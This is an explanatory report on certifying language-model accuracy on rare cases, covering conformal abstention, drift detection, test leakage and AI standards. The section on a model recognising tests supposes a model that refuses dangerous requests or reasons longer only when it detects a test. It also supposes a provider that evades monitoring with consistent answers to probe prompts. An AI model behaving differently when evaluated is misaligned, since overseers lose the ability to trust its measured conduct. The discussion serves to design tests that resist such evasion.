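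If the certificate's limit is 0.2%, that leaves 0.08% for failures the judge misses. With another 2.5% chance of error, the assessor can rule out a higher rate if experts find no failures in about 4,600 randomly chosen unflagged answers. Only one of the 98,902 unflagged answers is a failure, so the sample has about a 95% chance of containing none. Experts grade about 5,700 answers altogether. Without a judge, they would need to grade about 15,700 to give the same model the same chance of passing.

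This saves almost two-thirds of the labels, more than Dorner and colleagues' theorem seems to allow for a judge that makes more errors than there are failures. The theorem assumes that experts grade a uniformly random sample, but here they mostly grade the flagged answers, which include nearly all the failures.

The compromise also remains valid if the judge is worse than expected, because the calculation does not use the judge's TPR or FPR. If the judge missed half the failures, the sample of unflagged answers would probably contain at least one of them, and the assessor would have to grade more answers or withhold the certificate. An assessor who checked only the flagged answers would report half the true failure rate. The assessor therefore needs to sample the unflagged answers, where failures on obscure facts are most likely to turn up.

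The experts' own mistakes still affect the result. When nine flags in ten are false, a grader may start to dismiss them by habit or lean towards agreeing with the judge. The assessor should therefore mix flagged and unflagged answers and hide the judge's verdicts from the graders.

How much work the compromise saves depends on the judge. Suppose the hospital assistant fails on 2% of rare-disease questions, the limit is 4%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%. If the judge grades 3,000 answers, the experts must grade about 450, compared with about 540 for an expert-only test with a similar chance of passing. Grading 90 fewer answers would save about 23 hours of a specialist's time, which would hardly justify setting up the judge.

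## Can a model be certified to decline questions it would get wrong?

The specimen certificate counts a refusal as a failure, so the hospital assistant has to give the right treatment for nearly every rare disease. The hospital could settle for a weaker claim, that the assistant is wrong at most 4% of the time when it answers. The rest of the time it abstains, meaning it declines or passes the question to a specialist.

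It may be much easier to certify that the assistant declines questions it would get wrong. If it doesn't know the right treatment for 30% of rare-disease questions, it cannot honestly pass a 4% error limit on all of them. It could still meet that limit on the questions it answers, provided it recognises and declines most of the ones it would get wrong. Grading also takes less work, because a program can usually detect refusals and leave only the answers for experts to grade.

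### Choosing a threshold

To decide when to abstain, the assistant needs a score for its confidence in each answer. It might get this score by answering the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree, or by using the probability it assigns to its own words. Raw scores are a poor guide to how often the answers are wrong. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested open models on eight datasets and found average confidence between 74% and 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

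*Conformal calibration* uses graded examples to turn any such score into a threshold with a guarantee. An assessor could limit wrong answers to 4% of questions as follows.

1. Draw 999 random questions from the stratum, make the assistant answer all of them, and record its confidence each time.
2. Have experts grade the answers. Suppose 150 are wrong.
3. Rank the 150 mistakes by confidence, and set the threshold at the confidence of the 40th from the top.
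4. In use, let the assistant answer only when its confidence is above the threshold.

Adding one new question to the 999 makes 1,000. The assistant can give a wrong answer to the new question only if that answer is among the 40 most confident mistakes in the 1,000. The new question is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of this is at most 40/1,000, or 4%. The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is bad, but a bad score makes the assistant decline more questions it would have answered correctly.

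The argument works only if the new question is *exchangeable* with the calibration questions, meaning that their order carries no information. Random draws from one stratum meet this condition, but questions from elsewhere may not. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among the model's answers still exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

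The 4% is also a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines. In the example, 39 of the 150 mistakes are above the threshold. If the assistant answers 600 of the 999 questions, 39 of those 600 answers are wrong, or 6.5%. This is the error rate that matters to a doctor who receives an answer.

An assessor might therefore look for the lowest threshold at which fewer than 4% of the calibration answers are wrong. But with hundreds of thresholds to choose from, one may pass by luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an earlier method of this kind exceeds its target error rate. The paper's method starts from a threshold that separate data has shown to be safe, then loosens it slightly. In experiments, this let models answer more questions, but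 it gained little when the starting threshold was only just safe.

A simpler solution is to choose the threshold on one set of questions, freeze it, and test it on another. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) does this with Clopper–Pearson bounds. If the hospital assistant answers 180 of 300 new questions and gets two of them wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate of its answers is 3.5%, so it passes the 4% limit.

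The same paper distinguishes questions the model would get wrong from questions that have no answer, such as a request for a dose that leaves out the patient's weight. A score for whether a question was answerable poorly predicted whether the model would get it right. With thresholds based on that score, the upper bounds on the wrong-answer rate were still 31 to 47% for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Questions about obscure diseases are usually answerable, so a model that declines only unanswerable questions would seldom decline them.

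### Where an overall guarantee misses the tail

Researchers usually state conformal guarantees in terms of *coverage*, which here means the share of questions that the assistant does not answer wrongly. Suppose 1% of questions are about rare diseases, and coverage is 95.5% on common diseases and 45.5% on rare ones. Overall coverage is 0.99 × 95.5% + 0.01 × 45.5%, or 95%. The assistant meets a 95% guarantee even though it answers more than half of the rare-disease questions wrongly.

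Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25. Each patient would prefer a 95% guarantee for people exactly like themselves, but no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the data. Data from other patients can't rule out that this patient is an exception, so the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. A language model held to the same requirement would have to decline almost every question.

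This impossibility applies to inputs that almost never recur. If many doctors ask an identical question, an assessor can test that question by itself, but few questions in the long tail are repeated that often.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker goal, 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of patients. Aiming for 99.5% coverage overall would achieve this, because even if all the remaining errors fell in a single group of that size, they would affect only 5% of it. They proved that no method can do much better without further assumptions. To protect every group that makes up 1% of questions, the overall target would have to be 99.95%, and the assistant would probably have to decline many common questions that it could answer correctly.

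### Guarantees for groups named in advance

Useful guarantees are possible if the assessor names the groups of questions beforehand. The easiest method is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, such as one for common diseases and one for rare diseases. Each group then needs its own graded questions.

| Limit on wrong answers, as a share of the group's questions | Fewest graded questions for an average guarantee | Fewest for 95% confidence |
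|---|---|---|
| 4% | 24 | 74 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With 24 graded questions, the assessor has to set the threshold at the model's most confident mistake, which limits the chance of a wrong answer to 1 in 25. With fewer questions, no threshold can guarantee that 4% limit, so the assistant must decline every question in the group. Software can hide this problem by using the largest available score instead. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's predictions, points out that this gives coverage of only n/(n + 1). A group with nine calibration cases would get 90%, even if the stated guarantee were 95%.

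The middle column gives an average over all the calibration sets the assessor might have drawn. With 24 questions, there is about a 38% chance that the chosen threshold lets through more than 4% wrong answers. A certificate at 95% confidence needs 74 questions, the same number as a zero-failure test, and more if it covers many strata. Abstention therefore does not reduce the number of cases each stratum needs. Its advantage is that a model with a high failure rate can still pass.

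### What happens to answers about obscure people

A model can also withhold part of an answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 write short biographies and split them into separate claims. They scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five new attempts, then used conformal calibration to decide which claims to delete. The deletions raised the share of biographies without a false or unverifiable claim from about 25% to 80%, but removed about half the claims. One biography, of the Romanian political activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, was left with little more than his origin, his occupation and the years of his birth and death.

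The researchers labelled only 50 examples per dataset by hand and used half of them for calibration. The share of error-free outputs varied across random splits, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested this kind of filter on GPT-3.5's biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They divided the people into five groups by page views. With a single threshold for everyone, coverage was substantially lower for people who probably appear less in the training text. When they let the threshold vary with page views, coverage was close to the target in every group, but the filter deleted more claims about obscure people. The least-viewed group contained 1.5% of the biographies, or about 88 of the 5,890 used for calibration.

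This is the most direct evidence that group-wise calibration can work on the long tail, but the guarantee was loose because a biography with up to three false claims counted as a success. When the researchers allowed no false claims and tried to keep most of the text, the method could rarely guarantee even a 50% chance of success. A language model produced the labels by checking claims against Wikipedia passages, so the guarantee covers only errors as judged by that model. Its judgments are probably least reliable for people whose Wikipedia pages contain little information.

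Cherian and colleagues also tried lowering the promised probability to preserve more of the answer. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee removed nearly all of the answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. To keep at least 70% of the claims in most answers to a set of medical questions, they had to lower the promised probability to between 50% and 85%. Giving an answer with a stated 63% guarantee is more honest than giving it unqualified, but few doctors would act on it without checking.

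Newer methods develop the same idea. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) requires its guarantee to hold within each group, such as a topic or a type of user. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) lets the threshold depend on features of the input and reports better reliability in subgroups. These methods can make better use of graded examples, but a guarantee for a rare group still requires graded examples from that group.

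### The price in unanswered questions

Kotte gives a formula for the smallest share of questions that a model must decline, even if its confidence scores rank its answers perfectly:

minimum abstention = (error rate − limit) / (1 − limit)

Suppose the assistant would get 52 of 100 rare-disease questions wrong, and at most 4% of the answers it gives may be wrong. Even if it declines only questions it would have got wrong, it has to decline 50. That leaves 50 answers with two mistakes, or exactly 4%.

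To keep errors to 10% of the answers they give, the open models in Kotte's study would have to decline at least 37.9% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and 78.2% of the real Google queries in NQ Open. The best model in Eiz AlDin and colleagues' test ranked the right rare disease first in 20.3% of cases, so it would have to decline at least 79% of cases to meet a limit of 4%. A more accurate model could decline fewer.

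Real confidence scores are imperfect, so models have to decline more than the minimum. With limits between 5% and 20%, the most successful of Kotte's three methods certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. Models were also most overconfident on the datasets where they made the most errors, which is a bad sign for rare strata.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025) report a much more favourable result in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*. Their method, which compares the probability a model gives its words with the probability from a simpler baseline, answered 77% of questions with a 2% error rate. But the published procedure sets the threshold for answering without using the 2% limit or any record of which calibration answers were wrong. It is hard to see how such a threshold could guarantee 2%, so the result is better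 read as a measurement on the datasets tested. Akter and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not account for how serious an error is.

A certificate that limits only wrong answers has an obvious loophole, because an assistant that declines every rare question makes no mistakes on them. A less extreme case can look respectable:

| Questions | Number | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
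|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases | 9,000 | 8,550 (95%) | 171 | 2% |
| Rare diseases | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 10 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,600 (86%) | 181 | 2.1% |

The assistant answers one in 20 questions about rare diseases, and a fifth of those answers are wrong, even though its overall figures suggest that it is careful and answers most questions.

A certificate should therefore include, for each stratum, an upper bound on the error rate among answers and a lower bound on the share of questions answered. In the earlier test, the assistant answered 180 of 300 rare-disease questions, which implies with 95% confidence that it answers at least 55% of such questions. The error bound of 3.5% also has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence.

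Whether 55% is enough depends on what happens to the other questions. If a specialist takes them over, the assistant saves more than half of the specialist's work on questions of this kind, not counting any checking. If no specialist is available, a refusal leaves the doctor without help and should count as a failure in the certificate, as it does in the specimen.

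## How long does a certificate stay valid, and can it be gamed?

The specimen certificate expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, settings, documents, guideline or mix of questions changes. A hospital can freeze the model and its settings if it runs an open model on its own computers, but when it rents one over the internet, it requests the model by name and the provider decides which model that name refers to.

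### When the provider changes the model

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how much can change in a year. In September 2025, the study had four language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the service used for the audit. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Given identical prompts, it still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as much. Facchini can't say what caused the change, partly because the 2025 test did not record which model the provider served.

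Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider did not give the notice it had promised. A certificate with a fixed expiry date may therefore outlast the model it describes.

Users can detect many changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models hosted by other companies. That is 0.86 changes per service per year, so a typical service would have about a 65% chance of going through a six-month certificate without a change. The 19 OpenAI services showed no changes, but the monitoring covered only the first few months of Facchini's year.

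Most services don't reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the model alters how often each one appears, so the answers alone are enough to detect it. As an example of what users could miss, they cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

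Neither method shows whether a change matters, because an alarm might come from a harmless software update or from a loss of accuracy on rare diseases. Monitoring the provider's model also won't reveal changes in the hospital's own document index.

### Testing for a shift in behaviour

An assessor could instead test the behaviour that the certificate covers. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for frequent checks because twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with a test that works like a series of bets.

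1. Send the same prompt to the certified version and the current one, and score both answers for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity.
2. Starting with a stake of 1, bet that the two versions' scores differ in a particular way. A small neural network chooses the bet from earlier results.
3. Multiply the stake by the outcome of the bet.
4. Repeat with new prompts, and raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

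If the behaviour hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs. The assessor can also set a tolerance for small changes. If the provider might withdraw the certified version, the assessor has to store that version's answers in advance.

Richter and colleagues tried the test on copies of Llama 3 8B whose safety training they had removed. The test detected even the least altered copies almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and false alarms stayed below 5%. In a comparison of translation quality, it nearly always distinguished Llama 3 from a better model after 100 prompts.

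A change confined to a rare stratum would be much harder to notice. Suppose the hospital assistant fails on 2% of all questions, and an update raises its failure rate on rare diseases, which make up 1% of questions, from 2% to 20%. The overall failure rate rises only to 2.18%. Even with the best possible bets, the test would need roughly 76,000 ordinary questions if the two versions make their mistakes independently, or about 2,400 if, apart from the added failures, they fail on the same questions. With questions only about rare diseases, it would need 33 and 24, respectively. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not designed for highly isolated changes, so the assessor should run it separately on each important stratum.

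This works best for large changes. Detecting a rise from 2% to 6% within the stratum would take about 110 to 280 questions. At the upper end, the assessor might as well issue a new certificate, which takes 300 questions.

### Carrying evidence to the next version

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that when a model changes materially, assessors can often reuse the task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures, but need new evidence about the changed model's outputs.

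Reusing a scoring procedure is safe only if the judge stays the same too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays. Every update changed the severity of the grades, and none passed an equivalence test. Agreement with the reference grades clearly rose after two updates and fell after two. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared old and new versions of three open judges. The two versions disagreed about which items belonged in the top 30% by 12 to 35 percentage points more than two runs of the same version did. The assessor therefore has to measure the judge's errors again after an update.

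The old version's test results can still provide some evidence about the new version. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, combine these results with the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse, then calculate the highest expected failure rate compatible with those beliefs. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old assistant fails at most 4% of the time.

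| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Worst expected failure rate, no new tests | After 20 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18.4% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 56.8% | 5.5% |

The untested figures are high because a new version that is worse might fail every time. A few correct answers make that very unlikely, but however many there are, the figure cannot fall below 4%, because that is the strongest claim the assessor has made about the old version. The figures are expected failure rates, not upper bounds at 95% confidence. They might justify keeping the assistant in use during a full test, but they are not a new certificate.

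Littlewood and colleagues show that using everything known about the old version as the prior for the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. An update might turn a terrible system, which testing would quickly expose, into a slightly bad one that could pass the test. In one of their examples, the worst expected failure rate after 10,000 tests without a failure is 0.0138%, while the prior taken from the old version gives 0.0083%.

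The assessor needs confidence that the new version is no worse on the rare stratum, and a higher average score does not provide it.

### When the facts or the questions change

A certificate can become false even if the assistant doesn't change. If a new guideline changes the right answer to 3% of rare-disease questions and the assistant keeps giving the old advice, the upper bound on its error rate rises from 3.9% to as much as 6.9%. This is a realistic danger. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested models on 1,709 revisions of medical recommendations and found that they often failed to take in the changes.

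The assessor does not have to repeat the whole test, because the new guideline would affect only about nine of the original 300 questions. Specialists could regrade the stored answers to those against the new guideline. But if the hospital also adds the guideline to the document index, the assistant has changed and has to answer the questions again.

The mix of questions may also change, such as when a hospital opens a genetics clinic. Zhao recommends a dated operational profile that the operator updates from usage records, together with a list of gaps and rules for when to reassess. Such a profile should be judged by how well it predicts later results.

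An auditor can update a certified bound without grading any answers by counting how often each kind of question appears in the log. If no kind of question has become more than 1.5 times as common as in the certified profile, a 4% bound rises to at most 6%, as long as the failure rate within each kind is unchanged. This rule doesn't cover entirely new kinds of question, so someone has to look for questions that don't fit the existing categories.

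Rare strata provide little data for such checks. A hospital group that receives 10,000 questions a month, 1% of them about rare diseases, needs three months to collect 300 of these. Privacy is another obstacle, because a rare disease combined with an age and a hospital may identify the patient. An outside assessor may see only counts. A common privacy safeguard is to withhold counts based on very few people, which would hide the rarest questions. The hospital could do the counting itself or, as Zhao suggests, collect extra examples of rare but important requests and correct for the extra sampling.

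### When the test leaks

A developer may train a model on test questions by accident or on purpose. Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 6%, and the test allows at most six failures in 300 questions. The assistant would have a 0.08% chance of passing if no questions had leaked, but about a 20% chance if half had leaked and it had memorised their answers.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that some of its public problems were in leading models' training data. Even a secret test becomes less secret with use, since every run sends the questions to the provider.

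| Kind of test | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret fixed set | Only the assessor holds the questions and answers | The provider sees the questions, and outsiders cannot check the test |
| Fresh questions | The assessor collects them after the developer has frozen the model | Experts have to supply new reference answers each time |
| Sealed draw from a public generator | Nobody knows in advance which questions will come up | It covers only what the generator can produce |

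In a sealed draw, the assessor publishes the program that generates the questions, and the developer freezes the model. A random number that nobody controls, such as the result of a public lottery, then selects the questions. Anyone can repeat the selection and confirm that the assessor did not pick easy ones.

The developer can still train on the generator's output. This is legitimate if the certificate covers exactly that output, because a model that has learned every fact in the stratum has the certified competence. But doctors seldom phrase their questions like the templates, so fresh questions from the log are the best protection for the hospital assistant. A sealed draw can add cheaper cases where a database records the answers.

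### When the model recognises the test

A provider could recognise test questions and send them to a better model. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could similarly evade monitoring by giving consistent answers only to the monitoring prompts, though they report no case of this. They did find that in September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on one third-party platform. This blocked their one-token test there, but they had no evidence of the motive.

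The model itself might also behave differently if a question looks like part of a test. This is a bigger problem for claims about conduct than for claims about competence, because a model can refuse a dangerous request during a test even if it would otherwise help. If it doesn't know the treatment for a rare disease, recognising the test won't help it answer correctly.

A model that recognizes a test could still score higher by reasoning for longer. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning improves recall of rare facts, so a certificate could be badly wrong if the assistant reasons at length in tests but answers quickly in use. A model might also guess when a question looks like an exam question and decline to answer when it comes from a doctor. None of the studies described here measured how often either happens with rare facts.

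The assessor can make a test harder to recognize by using real questions in their original wording and sending them through an ordinary account, mixed with normal traffic. Comparing reasoning length, number of searches and refusal rate between tests and normal use would reveal the most obvious differences. The most reliable check is to grade a random sample of answers the assistant has already given to doctors, because answers selected afterwards can't have received special treatment.

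### Repairing failures and testing again

Suppose a stratum contains 10,000 facts, and the assistant gets 500 of them wrong, a failure rate of 5%. A test of 300 facts finds about 15 of the errors. The developer corrects those 15 and reruns the same test. The assistant now answers all 300 questions correctly, which would normally rule out a failure rate above 1% at 95% confidence. But 485 errors remain, so the true rate is 4.85%.

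The calculation fails because it assumes that the test questions didn't influence the model. The old questions are still useful for checking that the repairs worked and that later updates don't undo them. If the developer found a general cause, such as a faulty conversion from pounds, the repair may also have fixed many untested cases, but confirming this requires a fresh random sample.

Fresh samples do not fully solve the problem, because a developer can keep retesting until the model passes. If a model's failure rate stays exactly at the limit and the model has a 5% chance of passing each test, ten attempts give it about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

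To allow for repeated attempts, the assessor can divide the permitted chance of error among them in advance, as with many strata. The assessor could allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. For a 4% limit with no failures allowed, the first three tests need 91, 108 and 125 questions, compared with 74 for a single test at 5%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass at least one of the three about 72% of the time.

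This works only if every attempt counts. A developer who runs ten private tests and publishes the best result has far exceeded the permitted 5% chance of error, and readers couldn't tell from the published result. The assessor should therefore draw the samples, keep the answers secret until the developer submits a frozen version, and publish every attempt, including the failures.

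## Do any standards, laws or certification schemes provide for this?

An assessor cannot make developers freeze a model before a test or publish their failed attempts. A law could require both, and so could a technical standard that regulators or large customers insist on. Most existing laws, standards and certification schemes cover an organisation's procedures, and the few that cover a model's measured performance set no limit on failures in rare cases.

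### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has its strictest rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The hospital assistant would probably count as high-risk too, because software that recommends treatments is usually a medical device. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

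Article 9 comes closer to a certificate. It requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. A 4% limit on failures in answers about rare diseases would fit this wording, but a limit on failures in all answers might fit too, and it would not protect patients with rare diseases. Article 13 requires performance figures for specific groups of people where appropriate. These groups might include patients with rare diseases, but the article does not mention rare facts or situations.

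The European Commission left the technical details to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) calls for standards under which providers "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" accuracy metrics and levels. It defines accuracy broadly as a system's ability to perform its intended task. It sets no numerical level, but allows the standards to include metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system where justified. A European standard for medical assistants could therefore include a failure limit for rare diseases.

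Providers don't have to follow these standards. But once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act (a *presumption of conformity*). Public authorities then have to prove that the provider does not comply, according to the Commission's guide to the standards.

### The European standards so far

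EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of these standards to be finished. CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, a technology regulation tracker, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it applies as a harmonised standard from 14 October, following a Commission decision in the Official Journal.

EN 18286 covers how a provider assigns responsibility, validates its systems, controls changes and reports serious incidents. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) comes with an extract of the October 2025 draft, in which quality means compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. If the hospital's supplier follows the standard, the hospital learns that the supplier has a procedure for validating the assistant, but not how often the assistant is wrong about rare diseases.

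The risk-management standard, EN 18228, went out for public comment as a draft in May 2026. It requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels" (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026); the provider sets those levels. The draft gives an assessor a reason to examine rare cases because it defines risk by the severity of harm as well as its probability. A provider applying this definition should identify a wrong treatment for a rare disease as a hazard, even if questions about rare diseases make up only 1% of use. The draft also has clauses on test plans and on testing in real-world conditions.

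A certificate for a rare stratum would fit best in the accuracy standard, which is the furthest behind of the three. In May 2025, the German standards body DIN planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document, according to its project entry *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN now lists accuracy as a separate project, EN 18229-4, with a start date of 4 August 2026 and no published draft. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will contain requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector, so it is unlikely to set a common failure limit.

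The Commission wanted all the standards by 31 August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* reports that in October 2025 the organisations asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also agreed to skip the final vote on any draft that did well in public comment. Their target was the last quarter of 2026, which looks unrealistic for an accuracy standard that became a separate project only in August.

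The late standards have also delayed the law's high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, mentions the late standards in its second recital. It postpones the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

### International standards

The best-known international certificate for AI, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), also concerns an organisation. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning a company's arrangements for developing or using AI responsibly. An outside certification body can audit these arrangements. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, lists ISO/IEC 42006 as a companion standard for such bodies. A company can hold this certificate without measuring any model's failure rate on a rare stratum. ISO/IEC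 42001 also differs from the Act in its goals and definitions, so the Commission does not accept it as a substitute for EN 18286.

ISO/IEC 23282 is much closer to the subject because it covers how to measure the accuracy of systems that process language. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the contents of the draft that DIN issued in September. The draft describes automatic metrics, ways to organise human graders, and methods for dozens of tasks, including question answering, translation and entity linking. It could give assessors common definitions of what they are measuring. But none of its headings mentions sample size, confidence intervals or rare subgroups. The draft is more than 110 pages long, and the requirements for test data and computing resources together fit on a single page.

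| Instrument | Status | What it covers | Failure limit or rare strata | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Published July 2026 | Provider's procedures | Neither | Provider or outside body |
| EN 18228 | Draft, May 2026 | Provider's risk management | Provider sets its own risk criteria | Provider or outside body |
| EN 18229-4 | Project begun August 2026 | Accuracy of AI systems | No published draft | Provider or outside body |
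| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Organisation's management of AI | Neither | Certification body |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Draft, September 2026 | Methods for measuring accuracy | No heading on either | Whoever runs the test |

The last column's entry for the European standards follows the Commission's request, which covers assessment by the provider and by an outside body. Self-assessment would weaken a statistical certificate, because a provider could choose easy questions or hide failed attempts.

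Portail Qualité also lists work on ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, and on ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing. These could eventually provide rules for independent assessors, but neither was finished as of July 2026.

### American guidance, private schemes and audit bills

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on measurement. Its draft NIST AI 800-2, from January 2026, recommends practices for choosing, running and reporting automated benchmark tests. NIST AI 800-3, from February 2026, covers the statistics and distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. Only the latter could support a certificate. Both documents are voluntary guidance, and neither sets a failure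 limit.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sets a numerical limit. In version 1.0 (December 2024), a system earns the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its answers break the benchmark's rules on harmful content. The official test uses about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories. A system with 11 violations would be under the limit, but the upper bound on its violation rate at 95% confidence would be 0.15%. If the prompts are spread evenly, each category has about 1,000, so even a category with no violations could have a true rate of up to 0.3% at the same confidence level.

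AILuminate's categories are types of harm, such as violent crime or self-harm, and do not separate common requests from rare ones. A system that refuses every prompt would score very well. AILuminate shows that an organisation can agree on a limit, hide the questions and publish grades, but a good grade is almost no evidence of competence on obscure facts.

AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, combines an outside audit of a company's safeguards with tests of the agent, including tests for invented answers. It is broader than a management certificate, but it certifies safeguards and does not bound the agent's failure rate on a stated distribution of inputs.

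Two California bills from 2025 addressed who may audit or certify AI. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence and reporting. SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Neither bill, as introduced, required an audit to measure competence on rare cases. Rules on independence would still help, because trusting a statistical certificate requires trusting whoever draws the sample.

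### Numerical targets in other industries

Other industries have set numerical reliability targets for decades. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would average one such error per century.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown system, each level limits the average probability that the equipment will fail dangerously when needed. The last column of the table shows how many failure-free trials it would take to support each limit by testing alone.

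| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000, but that is the lower end of the band. Numerically, the 4% limit in the specimen certificate would fall within SIL 1, the least demanding level. This comparison is rough, because IEC 61508's failure limits cover only dangerous failures and the standard requires much more than a test result.

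These targets work partly because the functions are narrow. A shutdown valve has to close when the pressure passes a set value, and an engineer can tell whether it closed. But specialists can disagree about whether an assistant's answer on treatment was acceptable, and the assistant may receive questions nobody foresaw.

Engineers also know how often people depend on the equipment, so they can use a probability to estimate expected harm. The hospital could do the same. Suppose it receives 1,200 rare-disease questions a year, the assistant fails on 4% of them, and doctors notice 95% of the mistakes. The assistant would give 48 wrong answers a year, and doctors would act on two or three of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on how serious the mistakes are and how reliably doctors notice them. Testing the assistant alone doesn't measure either.

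A single score can hide differences in severity. Rabanser and colleagues measure the safety of agents by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, with a weight of 0.25 for minor harm and 1 for serious harm. An agent that causes minor harm in 10% of tasks therefore gets the same score as one that causes serious harm in 2.5%. Aviation avoids this problem by setting a separate probability limit for each class of severity. The hospital could likewise allow 4% of answers to be unacceptable but only 0.5% to recommend a dangerous treatment.

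The third advantage is that engineers can use evidence from sources other than testing. If a shutdown system fails one time in 1,000 and an independent relief valve fails one time in 100, both fail about one time in 100,000. Engineers can support that figure with the parts' performance records instead of running the 299,572 trials without a failure that a direct test would need. They also have to show that no common cause, such as a power cut, would disable both.

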